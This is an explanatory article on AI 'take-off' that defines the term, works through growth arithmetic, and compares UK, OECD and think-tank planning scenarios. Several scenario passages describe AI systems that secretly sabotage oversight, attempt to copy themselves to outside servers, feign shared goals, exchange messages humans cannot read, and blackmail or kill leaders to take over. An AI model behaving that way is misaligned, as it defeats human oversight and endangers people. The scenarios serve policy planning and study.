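# AI take-off in government planning: what the term means and how societies could prepare

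## What "take-off" means in discussions of AI

An AI take-off is a period in which AI capabilities improve much faster than their earlier trend. Most accounts attribute this to AI systems doing a growing share of the research that improves AI, so that each round of improvement speeds up the next. Philosophers and computer scientists discussed the possibility for decades, mostly among themselves, before it entered government planning. For example, the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) calls one of its five possible futures "Take-Off". Economists used the word earlier. In *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), Rostow applied it to the start of sustained industrial growth.

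People who argue about take-off often mean different things by it. They may be thinking of what the best AI system can do, or of economic growth or unemployment. They may also mean either that the change will come soon or that it will be quick once it begins. Much of the field's vocabulary exists to distinguish these meanings.

### Good's explosion and Bostrom's three speeds

The British statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He predicted that a good enough machine could start designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then occur. People would no longer need to work, and whether the result was utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem.

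Six years later, Good set out the argument more fully in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in a passage that the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, treats as its basic statement. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and the result is what became known as an intelligence explosion. Good favoured building such a machine, and the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on doing so early.

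The argument includes no timescale. A round of redesign might take a week or ten years, and later rounds might bring smaller gains than earlier ones. Half a century later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how long take-off might last in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines take-off as starting when a machine roughly matches a representative adult who has the information sources and technical aids of a developed country. It ends at what he calls strong superintelligence, a level vastly greater than the combined intellect of present-day humanity. Between these points, the system may pass a "crossover", after which its own work drives most of its further improvement.

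Bostrom sorted take-offs by how long this climb lasts. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The duration matters to him because it limits how people can respond. In a slow take-off, governments can negotiate treaties, train experts and try one approach after another. A moderate take-off leaves time to apply existing institutions to the new problem but too little to build new ones. Bostrom imagines cheap digital workers entering the labour market in large numbers over a few years, and laid-off workers protesting for higher unemployment benefits, a guaranteed living wage or special taxes on the employers. In a fast take-off, people can rely only on what they prepared beforehand.

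He conceded that a moderate or fast transition has no precedent "outside myth and religion", but he thought a slow one improbable and expected any take-off to be "explosive".

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divide the scale differently. They call a take-off fast if it lasts days, weeks or months, and slow if it lasts years or decades. A six-month transition is therefore fast by their definition but moderate by Bostrom's. Writers also use the older terms "hard" and "soft". The LessWrong forum's reference page *ai takeoff* describes a hard take-off as an abrupt, local increase in capability, meaning that it happens in one place as well as quickly.

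### Christiano's test

Superintelligence is difficult to measure, and AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, notes that the criteria for whether a take-off has occurred are generally ambiguous. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that anyone could apply using statistics on world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A take-off counts as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

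If output grows at a steady annual rate g and doubles every T years, then (1 + g)^T = 2, so g = 2^(1/T) − 1.

| Time for world output to double | Steady annual growth |
|---|---|
| 24 years (roughly the recent pace) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

So a "slow" take-off in Christiano's sense includes four years in which the world economy grows by an average of about 19% a year, followed at some point by a year of 100% growth, which is not slow in the ordinary sense. According to the estimates in Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), the doubling of world output that ended in 1870 took 83 years, the next took 33, and the one that ended in 2019 took 19. Each of the four doublings between 1100 and 1913 took two to three times as long as the one after it. Since 1913 the ratio has stayed below two. Going straight from a doubling that takes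 more than four years to one that takes a single year would require a ratio above four, and the best candidate for a historical precedent is the agricultural revolution.

Even an economy that passes the test for a slow take-off could seem to change overnight. The forum post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* supposes that AI is a perfect substitute for human work and that AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles in a single year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. If human output is held constant, total output grows by about 2%, 7%, 20% and 50% in the four years before that. Together, those four years amount to just under a doubling, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete it. The take-off therefore counts as slow, even though growth was close to normal until three years before the one-year doubling began.

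The test is based on Christiano's expectation that very useful AI will transform the economy before overwhelmingly powerful AI exists. He reasons that weaker versions of a technology usually come first and usually have some value. People who expect a fast take-off think the weaker versions will matter much less. According to the essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gives a fast take-off about a one-in-three chance.

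### Three things that can take off

Bostrom measures take-off by AI capability, and Christiano measures it by economic output. It could also be measured by its social effects on employment, military power, public institutions and daily life. These three measures are connected, but any of them can change without the others.

Suppose that within a year AI systems go from helping with drug research to doing all of its desk work better than the best chemists. AI capability has taken off, but the output of new medicines barely changes because clinical trials and regulatory approval take as long as before. Chemistry students, meanwhile, read the news and switch to other subjects that autumn, a social effect that occurs even though output has hardly changed.

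For this reason, Davidson distinguishes the speed of a "capabilities takeoff" from that of an "impact takeoff", and shows that either can be faster than the other. If regulation, safety concerns and other obstacles hold back the use of AI and ease only over decades, a sudden rise in capability produces a gradual rise in impact. If organisations adopt each generation of AI more quickly than the last, impact accelerates faster than capability. In an extreme case he describes, rules keep AI out of the economy almost entirely until a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, seizes power by force, with no earlier sign of the danger in growth figures.

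Physical bottlenecks can also hold output down, because thinking can't replace materials such as the bricks in a house. In the growth model that Davidson uses, unlimited cognitive labour raises world output only about fourfold if machines, buildings and the level of technology stay the same. That number depends on his assumptions about how well cognitive labour can substitute for equipment. The existence of a limit is more certain than its size, and it is a reason to treat output as a late and partial sign of what AI can do.

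Davidson measures take-off in capability as the number of years between the point at which AI systems could readily take over 20% of the world's cognitive tasks and the point at which they could take over all of them. He weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find the necessary changes profitable and could make them within a year if they gave them priority. This period starts well below human-level AI and ends about where Bostrom's take-off begins, so the same forecaster can give a different speed for each. In the summary published by the foundation Open Philanthropy, Davidson's median for going from 20% to 100% is about three years, and his best guess for going from human-level AI to superintelligence is less than one year.

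There is no comparable measure of social effect. Davidson suggests timing how long AI takes in each domain to go from making a significant difference to changing the domain beyond recognition, and he expects this time to differ between, say, the economy and the military. The research organisation Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares the pace of change with the pace at which institutions work, and warns of challenges arriving on a timescale "far shorter than what human institutions are designed for". On that view, a change that takes three years could be manageable for a software company but far too fast for a parliament.

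### Speed is separate from date

How soon a take-off begins and how long it lasts are different questions. Bostrom points out that someone could expect a very long wait and then a very rapid rise. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, a prediction that the website SuperintelligenceRecord lists as failed. That failure leaves open how quickly machines would improve once the process started. In Davidson's 2023 model, the median year for human-level AI was 2043, two decades away, but the median take-off lasted about three years.

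The phrase "slow take-off" is confusing because it sounds like a prediction that little will happen for a long time. The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* recommends thinking of Christiano's version as smooth instead. A smooth take-off could well finish at an earlier date than an abrupt one.

Davidson argues that, for a given difficulty of building human-level AI, it arrives sooner with a gradual take-off than with an abrupt one, because the earlier systems are more useful for the research. But if human-level AI is easier to build, it tends to arrive sooner and the take-off tends to be faster. Evidence that AI is arriving early is therefore not enough to determine how abrupt the change will be.

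### From capability to jobs

Capability is what AI systems can do, as distinct from how widely people use them. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that performs at human level or above on most cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, and AI could meet this one years before it meets a stricter one such as Davidson's. Davidson requires human-level performance on virtually all cognitive tasks, though many systems can meet the standard together. He also includes the mental part of manual work, so a plumber's diagnosis of a leak and choice of repair are cognitive tasks, but turning the wrench is not.

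Adoption is the use of AI by firms, public bodies and individuals, including how much autonomy they give it. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could perform or assist with. Displacement is the loss of jobs or working hours because AI does work that people used to do.

If an AI system could do or help with seven of the ten tasks in a payroll clerk's job, the clerk's exposure is 70%, even if the employer has never bought any AI. Adoption begins when the employer installs the system, and deepens when the employer lets it send out payslips without a human check. Displacement follows only if the employer then cuts the post or its hours. The employer might instead give the clerk other work, or find that cheaper payroll services bring in more customers. High exposure therefore doesn't mean that jobs will be lost. The Government Office for Science made a related correction to its own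 method in 2026, when it separated labour displacement from adoption to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with what happens to jobs.

A forecast states what someone expects to happen, usually with a probability. For example, Davidson's simulation assumes that full automation arrives by 2100, and gives a 10% chance that going from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating 100% takes less than about ten months and a 10% chance that it takes more than twelve and a half years. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, which planners use to test their plans. The Government Office for Science states that its scenarios are not predictions and attaches no likelihoods to them. The scenarios also leave out any response by the UK government, so that departments can try different policies against the same future. A take-off can therefore be worth planning for even if planners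 think it unlikely, provided that it would do enough damage to an unprepared government.

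## How official reports describe a take-off

The UK Government Office for Science first used the name "Take-Off" in the second edition of its AI scenarios, published in June 2026. The first edition, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), grew out of work for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, and called one of its two most advanced futures "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge". By the second edition, AI had improved so much that the office rewrote every scenario and changed what its most advanced future contains.

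### How the office built the scenarios

For the first edition, the Government Office for Science chose five factors that were both important to the future of AI and highly uncertain: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it and how well countries cooperate. It then described two plausible extremes for each factor in 2030. This gave 32 possible combinations, many of which made little sense. The team checked every outcome against every other, using morphological analysis, and ended up with 13 combinations that seemed coherent. Experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative.

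Under this procedure, a future that closely resembled another would tend to lose the vote however likely it was, so the selection of these five is not evidence that they are more likely than the others.

For the second edition the office kept the same factors, which it calls critical uncertainties, but separated labour displacement from adoption. That makes six. "Distribution" now covers how widely the best AI is spread among companies, countries and users, and "security" covers both whether AI systems stay under human control and how much damage malicious users do with them. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every factor:

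| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A score of 1 is the lowest outcome that the Government Office for Science considers plausible for 2030, but it can still mean a large change. A capability score of 1 means that AI systems are substantially more capable than those of 2026, and an adoption score of 1 means that people use AI widely. High scores aren't always good. A 5 for security means that AI systems generally act as intended, but a 5 for displacement means that they mainly replace workers.

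The table has only three levels of capability because the office starts from three trajectories. In the first, progress slows, and by 2030 AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In the second, progress continues at its recent pace, and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In the third, progress takes off, which the office explains as rapid acceleration compared with current trends, and AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

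The two slow futures differ mainly in who controls AI and how much they trust it. In Slow Burn, a fall in AI share prices in 2028 temporarily slows growth, organisations give AI little autonomy, and job losses mostly affect junior staff. In Open Frontier, AI is no more capable than in Slow Burn, but models that anyone can download nearly match the best commercial ones. Businesses adopt them cheaply, criminals and hostile states use them for cyberattacks, and operators occasionally lose control of a system completely.

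The middle trajectory also leads to two futures, and in both, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, people keep directing and checking AI's work, real wages rise and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, firms use the same abilities to automate jobs outright. Two American companies supply the systems most users rely on, much of the profit leaves the UK, and unemployment rises to recession levels.

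### The Take-Off scenario

In Take-Off, the leading AI systems pass human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in 2029. The main cause is automated AI research, which sets off rapid rounds of improvement. The Government Office for Science also credits larger models, more efficient algorithms and better supporting software. The resulting systems learn continuously, very rarely make mistakes and can pursue a goal for any length of time. They compress decades of scientific progress into a few years, and AI-guided robots handle complex tasks in many industries. Drug development still has to wait for clinical trials, although these move faster than ever before. AI companies still pay people to record their screens while solving the few tasks that are difficult for AI.

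The United States controls the best systems. Its leading AI companies have combined their efforts in a partnership with the government, which uses each new system first. The other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) get limited access several months later, and the public several months after that. China has nationalised its AI sector and is close behind. The office compares the tension between the two countries to the Cold War. Each fears that even a small lead by the other could leave it blind and defenceless against cyberattack, so both adopt AI quickly and put safety second. The UK and other middle powers lose much of their influence because they cannot compete.

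Meanwhile, the leading AI system is misaligned. During training it acquired goals that include resisting human control, and its developers did not notice. Because of the race, they have given it control over critical systems. It secretly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but each incident looks isolated or doubtful, and each repair appears to work. Its reasoning has become too opaque for anyone to check.

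Working life changes abruptly from 2029. Most firms automate many jobs that people can do remotely, and large enterprises can operate with very few staff. Unemployment rises above recession levels, but the economy still grows fast because asset owners' spending and an investment boom keep demand up. Many new jobs appear in work that requires dexterity, physical presence or human contact, or that the law forbids firms to automate. But only half of the people AI replaces find new jobs, and many of those jobs are less secure or pay less. Entry-level recruitment collapses in many sectors.

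Those who still have professional jobs oversee teams of AI agents. They keep the formal right to approve important decisions, but they almost always accept recommendations they struggle to understand. This change in the labour market adds to the security problem, because a system with hidden goals gains influence whenever someone approves its work without checking it.

The Government Office for Science also describes how each scenario might develop by 2040. In the take-off scenario, growth could reach unprecedented levels, and large-scale automation of physical work looks increasingly likely. Without intervention, most of the gains go to the owners of computing power, energy and capital. In trying to gain or keep power, the AI systems could disrupt infrastructure or use their scientific abilities to cause harm. In the most extreme case, they could threaten human existence.

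This depends on several assumptions that the office calls highly uncertain. The world's stock of AI chips must keep growing exponentially, and training must keep getting more efficient. AI must become much cheaper than employing a person for the same job. Organisations must change how they work, and the UK must keep its access to foreign models. The office also generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, but says that law, culture or scarce computing power could keep adoption and job losses low even if capability rises sharply.

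### From Knife's Edge to Take-Off

Two scenarios in the 2024 edition had the maximum score for capability. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", powerful open-source models cause serious harm through accidents and misuse. In "Knife's Edge", highly capable AI is quickly becoming part of the economy and daily life, and one system may be so general that nobody can evaluate it for every use. The Government Office for Science merged the two into "Take-Off".

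| Scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI (2024) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge (2024) | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Take-Off (2026) | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The columns don't match exactly, because the office renamed and adjusted the factors between editions. Safety changed most, from 4 in Knife's Edge to 1 in Take-Off. The office says it wanted to define the risk of misalignment more clearly and bring in themes from the other scenario. It lowered cooperation from 2 to 1 to reflect the AI race. It gives no reason for the smaller changes to access and use.

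Readers of the first edition could compare how a policy would fare in two worlds with equally capable AI, one fairly safe and the other very unsafe. The merger removed this useful comparison, because the second edition has only the unsafe world.

### Which harms come from speed?

The Government Office for Science's scenarios don't isolate the effect of a take-off, because no two of them differ only in how fast AI improves. The closest scenario to Take-Off is Transformation Economy, which has a different score on every factor except cooperation.

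In both scenarios, only half of displaced workers find new jobs. Unemployment reaches recession levels in Transformation Economy and exceeds them in Take-Off. So by the office's account, most of the damage to employment would happen even if AI continued on its recent path without accelerating, provided that firms used it mainly to replace people.

The other dangers also occur in scenarios without a take-off. Operators lose control of AI systems in Open Frontier, where capability is lowest, and international cooperation is as poor in Transformation Economy as in Take-Off. However, no scenario describes a take-off without these harms.

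Because of this gap, officials who rely on the scenarios might conclude that they should prepare for rapid progress by preventing misalignment, and that the other effects would then be manageable. But elsewhere in the same report, the Government Office for Science reasons that more secure AI would displace more workers, because employers would trust it with more autonomy and less supervision. A safe take-off might therefore harm the labour market as much as a dangerous one, with similar costs for the finance ministry.

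A scenario that combines a take-off with poor security and little cooperation may be more coherent than one in which everything else goes well. According to the office, safety measures tend to lag behind capability, and the lag may grow when capability improves faster. More capable systems also encourage rivalry between states. But these are tendencies, and the office mentions opposite ones. It says dangerous AI could push countries to cooperate, as happens in Augmented Growth after a series of serious incidents. The combination of maximum capability and fairly high safety also passed the coherence check for the first edition.

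An annex to the second edition partly fills the gap. It describes the three capability trajectories separately from the rest of the scenarios, and the office invites departments to use them on their own. A team working on pensions could take the third trajectory, in which AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, and assume that the systems do what their operators want. But the annex is almost entirely about what AI can do. It has no figures or narrative for unemployment, growth or public services in such a world, so the team would have to work these out itself.

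### A take-off in capability, with ordinary growth

In the Government Office for Science's Take-Off scenario, growth reaches the level of the post-war boom. The office gives no percentage, but Britain's economy grew by about 3% a year in the 1950s and 1960s. Even Christiano's slow take-off requires world output to double in four years, which means growth of about 19% a year. Growth would fall far short of that even if the office had in mind Japan, the fastest-growing large economy of the period, at roughly 10% a year.

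The scenario cannot pass this test because AI overtakes experts in 2029 and the main narrative stops in 2030, which leaves no time for output to double over the following four years. Any take-off in output would have to come in the 2030s, and the office says only that growth then could be unprecedented.

Growth figures might not distinguish Take-Off from Augmented Growth, a milder scenario with steady progress and a well-functioning labour market. In Augmented Growth, the office says the economy could expand by as much as a third over the 2030s, or 2.9% a year. If "post-war boom" refers to Britain's own record, growth in Take-Off would be about the same as that upper figure. GDP in 2030 could therefore look similar in both scenarios, even with unemployment stable in Augmented Growth and above recession levels in Take-Off.

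In the British report, "take-off" refers to capability. The office uses the term both for the third trajectory, which is a claim about how good AI becomes, and for the much broader fifth scenario, which adds an arms race, a deceptive AI system and mass unemployment. An official who says "in a take-off" could mean either.

### The OECD's accelerating path

Other governments have taken part in similar exercises. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted the work behind CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, which examines what different paths of AI development could mean for national and global security. The closest counterpart to the British trajectories comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four paths, in which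 progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members.

Hobbs and colleagues reviewed research published up to October 2025, interviewed nine experts in computer science and robotics, and extended existing trends to 2030. They describe each path using nine indicators of AI ability: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, learning and memory, vision, physical manipulation, and robotic intelligence. Each indicator has five levels, and level 5 is roughly human performance. In late 2024, the best AI systems were at level 2 or 3 on all nine.

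If progress stalls, the scores hardly move by 2030. If it slows, language rises to 4 and most other abilities end up at 3. If it continues, AI reaches 4 on six indicators and 3 on the others, and can complete many professional tasks that would take a person about a month. If progress accelerates, AI reaches 5 on seven indicators and 4 on the two that involve physical work. AI systems then do almost all the professional tasks that people do on computers, work towards broad goals and change those goals when circumstances change. Robots still largely lag behind people unless they are built for a particular role.

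The acceleration results from continued gains from larger models and training in reasoning, new breakthroughs, and AI coding assistants' growing contribution to AI development. Hobbs and colleagues add that higher investment, rapid adoption or supportive policy could produce the same result. They compare the acceleration to the cost of reading DNA, which fell faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020 as new methods replaced old ones. They compare steady progress to the growth of computer chips, a slowdown to the discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s, and a stall to the speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off at about 500 knots.

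They also sketch two more speculative versions of the accelerating path. In one, AI matches people on the physical indicators too, which they treat as one possible definition of AGI. In the other, AI exceeds human level on all seven remaining indicators and becomes superintelligent. The UK's Take-Off, where AI is ahead of experts at nearly every cognitive task, appears to fall between the main path and the superintelligent version.

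Unlike the British scenario, the OECD's path has no arms race, hidden goals or unemployment rate. It describes capability and its causes, and comments only briefly on how society might react. For example, Hobbs and colleagues note that the technology might advance faster than institutions adapt, so rapid progress could coincide with slow adoption and falling public acceptance. The narrower scope makes the paper better suited to isolating the effects of speed, but a government that used it would have to work out nearly all of those effects itself.

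Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the four paths because they consider the evidence too weak to rule any of them out. When asked what they expected by 2030, their nine experts described performance that fit the slowing and continuing paths. Some considered the accelerating path or even superintelligence plausible by then, while others doubted that AI would reach human level even over several decades. All had little confidence in their predictions. Nine people are too few to settle the question, but their answers show that acceleration was not the central expectation even among specialists who took it seriously.

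The paper also contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, providing what the OECD describes as "empirical foresight" for the report's assessment of safety. Hobbs and colleagues thank members of the Safety Report's writing team for their input on the paper, and the nine experts they interviewed included the report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

### Faster than which trend?

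Both the British and the OECD reports define acceleration relative to a trend, so what counts as acceleration depends on the trend chosen. Both draw on measurements by METR, a group that tests the length of tasks AI can complete by itself. METR defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need, and looks for the length at which AI succeeds about half the time.

Hobbs and colleagues start from a software task length of about two hours in 2025, doubling every seven months. On their other paths, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last if progress slows, or 10% less time if it accelerates. Between October 2025 and the middle of 2030, the length would double a little under five times on the slowing path, about eight times on the continuing path and about sixteen times on the accelerating one.

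The accelerating path also has a mathematical oddity. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, the total time for all future doublings is

7 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 7 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 70 months.

The length of task would therefore become infinite in less than six years, around the middle of 2031. No real process can do this, so the formula can only hold for a while. Still, the formula shows how a modest speed-up, applied repeatedly, turns into the kind of explosion Good imagined. Hobbs and colleagues avoid the problem by stopping in 2030 and reporting any length above one month as more than a month.

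On the stalling path, AI never gets beyond software tasks of about four hours. But the Government Office for Science reports that METR's figure had reached 12 hours by February 2026, the month in which the OECD published its paper. That is three times the stalling path's limit, and more than even the accelerating path would have reached by that date. This makes the stalling path hard to defend, at least for software, although one measurement of one kind of task doesn't prove that a take-off had begun.

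The British report also gives figures that are hard to reconcile. The office cites a doubling time of about seven months for task length, but it also says that task length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or one doubling about every three months.

By 2030, in the trajectory where progress merely continues, AI can complete tasks that would take an experienced person a month or longer. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the length of tasks AI can complete would reach a month (160 working hours) in the spring of 2028 if it doubled every seven months, and in early 2027 if it doubled every three. An official who saw AI finishing month-long software projects in 2027 might call it a take-off or the ordinary trend, depending on which doubling time they had in mind.

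The Government Office for Science warns that METR's tasks are more structured than most office work and that a system that succeeds half the time is not reliable. It also says that it did not derive its scenarios from any single benchmark. These are good reasons not to base a forecast for 2028 on a chart of software tasks, but they also mean that the office has no agreed measurement that officials could use to tell which of its three trajectories AI is following.

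### A take-off with two endings

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, is not an official body, but it designed its five AI scenarios mainly for policymakers. The paper version, *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), summarises one of them as "rapid takeoff driven by self improving AI systems". The web version, *The future of AI*, calls the same scenario "Take-off" and describes the scenarios as ranging from a new AI winter, a period of disappointment and falling investment, to an intelligence explosion.

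The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI research done by AI produces fast progress and whether one dominant developer or several competing ones control the most advanced systems. The arms race between the United States and China has its own scenario, but the take-off scenario also involves rivalry. In it, the Centre for Future Generations assumes that both governments support their leading companies and that the race overrides safety concerns. Every scenario has two endings, and those of the take-off scenario separate the speed of progress from alignment.

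The story begins with companies using AI agents to automate their own research. By early 2027, agents draft contracts, prepare tax filings and do much other office work, often better than junior professionals. By the summer of 2028, an American and a Chinese company have almost fully automated their research, with tens of thousands of agents designing experiments and exchanging messages that people cannot read. The American company starts selling its system to the public in November, and the Chinese company responds two months later with a family of systems that the Centre for Future Generations calls superintelligent.

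Unemployment then jumps in many countries with weak labour protection. In late 2029 a terrorist group uses a freely available model to help make a virus, and governments only just contain it. Yet productivity is soaring, and by 2030 AI systems run entire organisations while their human leaders approve what the systems recommend.

The story then splits into two endings. In the first, AI systems broadly act in people's interests, though some pursue their own aims. World economic growth reaches double digits in about 2031, and by the following year most countries have a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. In the second, most advanced systems have only pretended to share human goals. In early 2032 they kill or blackmail political and business leaders, then build a successor that takes over the world.

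The shared first half is more useful to a planner than either ending. Rising unemployment, cyberattacks and a narrowly avoided pandemic all happen before anyone can know whether the leading systems are aligned, so a government would face the same decisions in 2029 whichever ending followed. The UK's Take-Off cannot show this, because its leading system is misaligned from the start.

Double-digit economic growth arrives two to three years after AI research becomes almost fully automatic, so AI capability takes off well before output does. Even at 10% a year, world output would take a little over seven years to double, so growth would have to speed up considerably to count as a take-off by Christiano's test.

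The scenario by Özcan and colleagues includes named companies, release dates and even a population figure for 2196, and each added detail makes the exact sequence less likely. They offer it as one of several futures for testing decisions, and it is more useful as a list of problems that might arise close together than as a prediction of when each will occur.

| Scenario | What it counts as a take-off | By when | Main cause | Probabilities |
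|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-Off (Government Office for Science) | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | From 2029 | Automated AI research, with larger models and better algorithms | None; outside the report's scope |
| Progress Accelerates (Hobbs and colleagues) | AI matches or surpasses people in most or all cognitive abilities | 2030 | Larger models, new breakthroughs and help from AI coding assistants | None; most experts' expectations fitted slower paths |
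| Take-off (Centre for Future Generations) | AI improves itself at an accelerating pace, beyond human oversight | AI research almost fully automated by summer 2028 | AI takes over its own development, supported by heavy investment in computing | No single outcome predicted |

The three accounts agree closely on what AI would be able to do and roughly when, but they are not independent. Hobbs was one of the outside experts who advised on or reviewed the British scenarios, and both Hobbs and Docherty contributed to the Centre's. Davidson, whose model of take-off speeds the previous section described, also advised the Centre. The British and OECD texts even share wording, as both describe robots that can manage "complex tasks in dynamic real-world environments". The agreement among the three accounts therefore reflects the views of one fairly small community, and a government should not treat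 it as three separate confirmations.

They differ more on how much take-off depends on AI doing AI research. Hobbs and colleagues treat this as one of three causes, and think the other two might be enough without it. The Centre for Future Generations makes it the defining feature of its scenario, though its effect is still limited. By mid-2026 in that scenario, AI agents have doubled the pace at which companies develop new algorithms, but overall progress is only 1.5 times as fast because the companies lack the computing power to run more experiments at once.

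## How AI research done by AI could speed up progress

In practice, Good's loop, in which AI designs better AI, consists of writing code, running experiments and trying new training methods. Better AI systems should make each round of this work faster. But each round is also harder than the last, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. Progress accelerates only if AI systems improve at research fast enough to more than offset the added difficulty.

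### The growth model

Economists have a standard model of this contest, which they use for research of all kinds. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work a company can get out of a fixed set of chips. Let R be the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to effort. If λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth, and a lower value means that researchers duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β = 0.8, each doubling of A cuts the growth that a given effort produces by about 43%.

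As long as people do the research, research effort R rises only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does the research, R rises with the level of software, A, because better software lets the same chips run more or smarter AI researchers. If R is proportional to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then accelerates if λ is greater than β, slows down if λ is smaller, and continues with software doubling at regular intervals if the two are equal.

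Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. This factor is about 0.87 if λ−β = 0.2 and about 1.15 if λ−β = −0.2.

| | λ−β = 0.2 | λ−β = 0 | λ−β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Sixth doubling | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 1.5 months | 6 months | 24 months |
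| Time for the first ten doublings | 35 months | 60 months | 121 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. A small difference in the exponents determines whether that takes three years or ten, and an observer could barely tell the two cases apart during the first year.

On the accelerating curve, all the future doublings together take 6 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 46 months, after which software would be infinitely good. The OECD's accelerating path has the same defect. No real process can reach that point, because a fixed set of chips can do only so much however well it is programmed, and β must rise as software approaches that limit. Training time would become a constraint sooner. By the eleventh doubling, software would have to double every six weeks, but training an AI system from scratch takes months, as Eth and Davidson (2025) point out in *Will AI R&D automation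 cause a software intelligence explosion?*. The formula is therefore useful for estimating how the process starts, but not much help in predicting where it ends.

The values of λ and β for a laboratory staffed by AI are unknown, so Davidson asks a question that past data can help answer: when the total research effort so far doubles, how many times does software double? In the model, the answer is λ ÷ β, and a value above one means that software progress accelerates. Eth and Davidson looked at how quickly research effort has improved AI algorithms and concluded that the loop could overcome diminishing returns, which is a weaker claim than saying it will. The data come from human researchers whose supply of chips was also growing fast, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to the researchers.

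### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this as one of the strongest objections to the idea that better software alone could lead to runaway AI progress, because beyond some point, extra researchers might achieve nothing without extra computing power.

In the growth model, a fixed supply of chips can make software progress slow down instead of speeding up. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, the model gives the accelerating curve. Suppose those values stay the same, but research effort is the square root of labour times computing power, so that both matter equally, and the company gets no new chips. Doubling the software still doubles the AI labour, but research effort rises only by a factor of √2. The exponent on A falls from 0.2 to 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so each doubling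 takes 1.23 times as long as the last.

Companies do get new chips. The Government Office for Science cites an estimate that the performance of the leading clusters has doubled every ten months since 2020. If computing power for experiments keeps growing at that rate, progress in the example settles at a steady pace, with software doubling every six months. That is very fast but not an explosion, because the supply of chips determines the speed.

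The square-root formula also makes the feedback loop look fairly strong, because it assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for missing chips. In a stricter model, labour and computing power are more like drivers and lorries. Adding labour without adding chips eventually stops helping, just as hiring more drivers moves no more goods once every lorry has a driver.

Critics of models in which a shortage of chips soon limits progress say there is little evidence for the assumption that today's companies are already near that limit. If a single slow researcher had all the chips of a leading laboratory, someone who assumed that labour and chips were in balance there would conclude that a thousand more researchers could hardly help, which is obviously wrong. Computing power has grown much faster than research staff, so real laboratories may also be short of labour. AI could then speed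 up their work a great deal before chips became the constraint.

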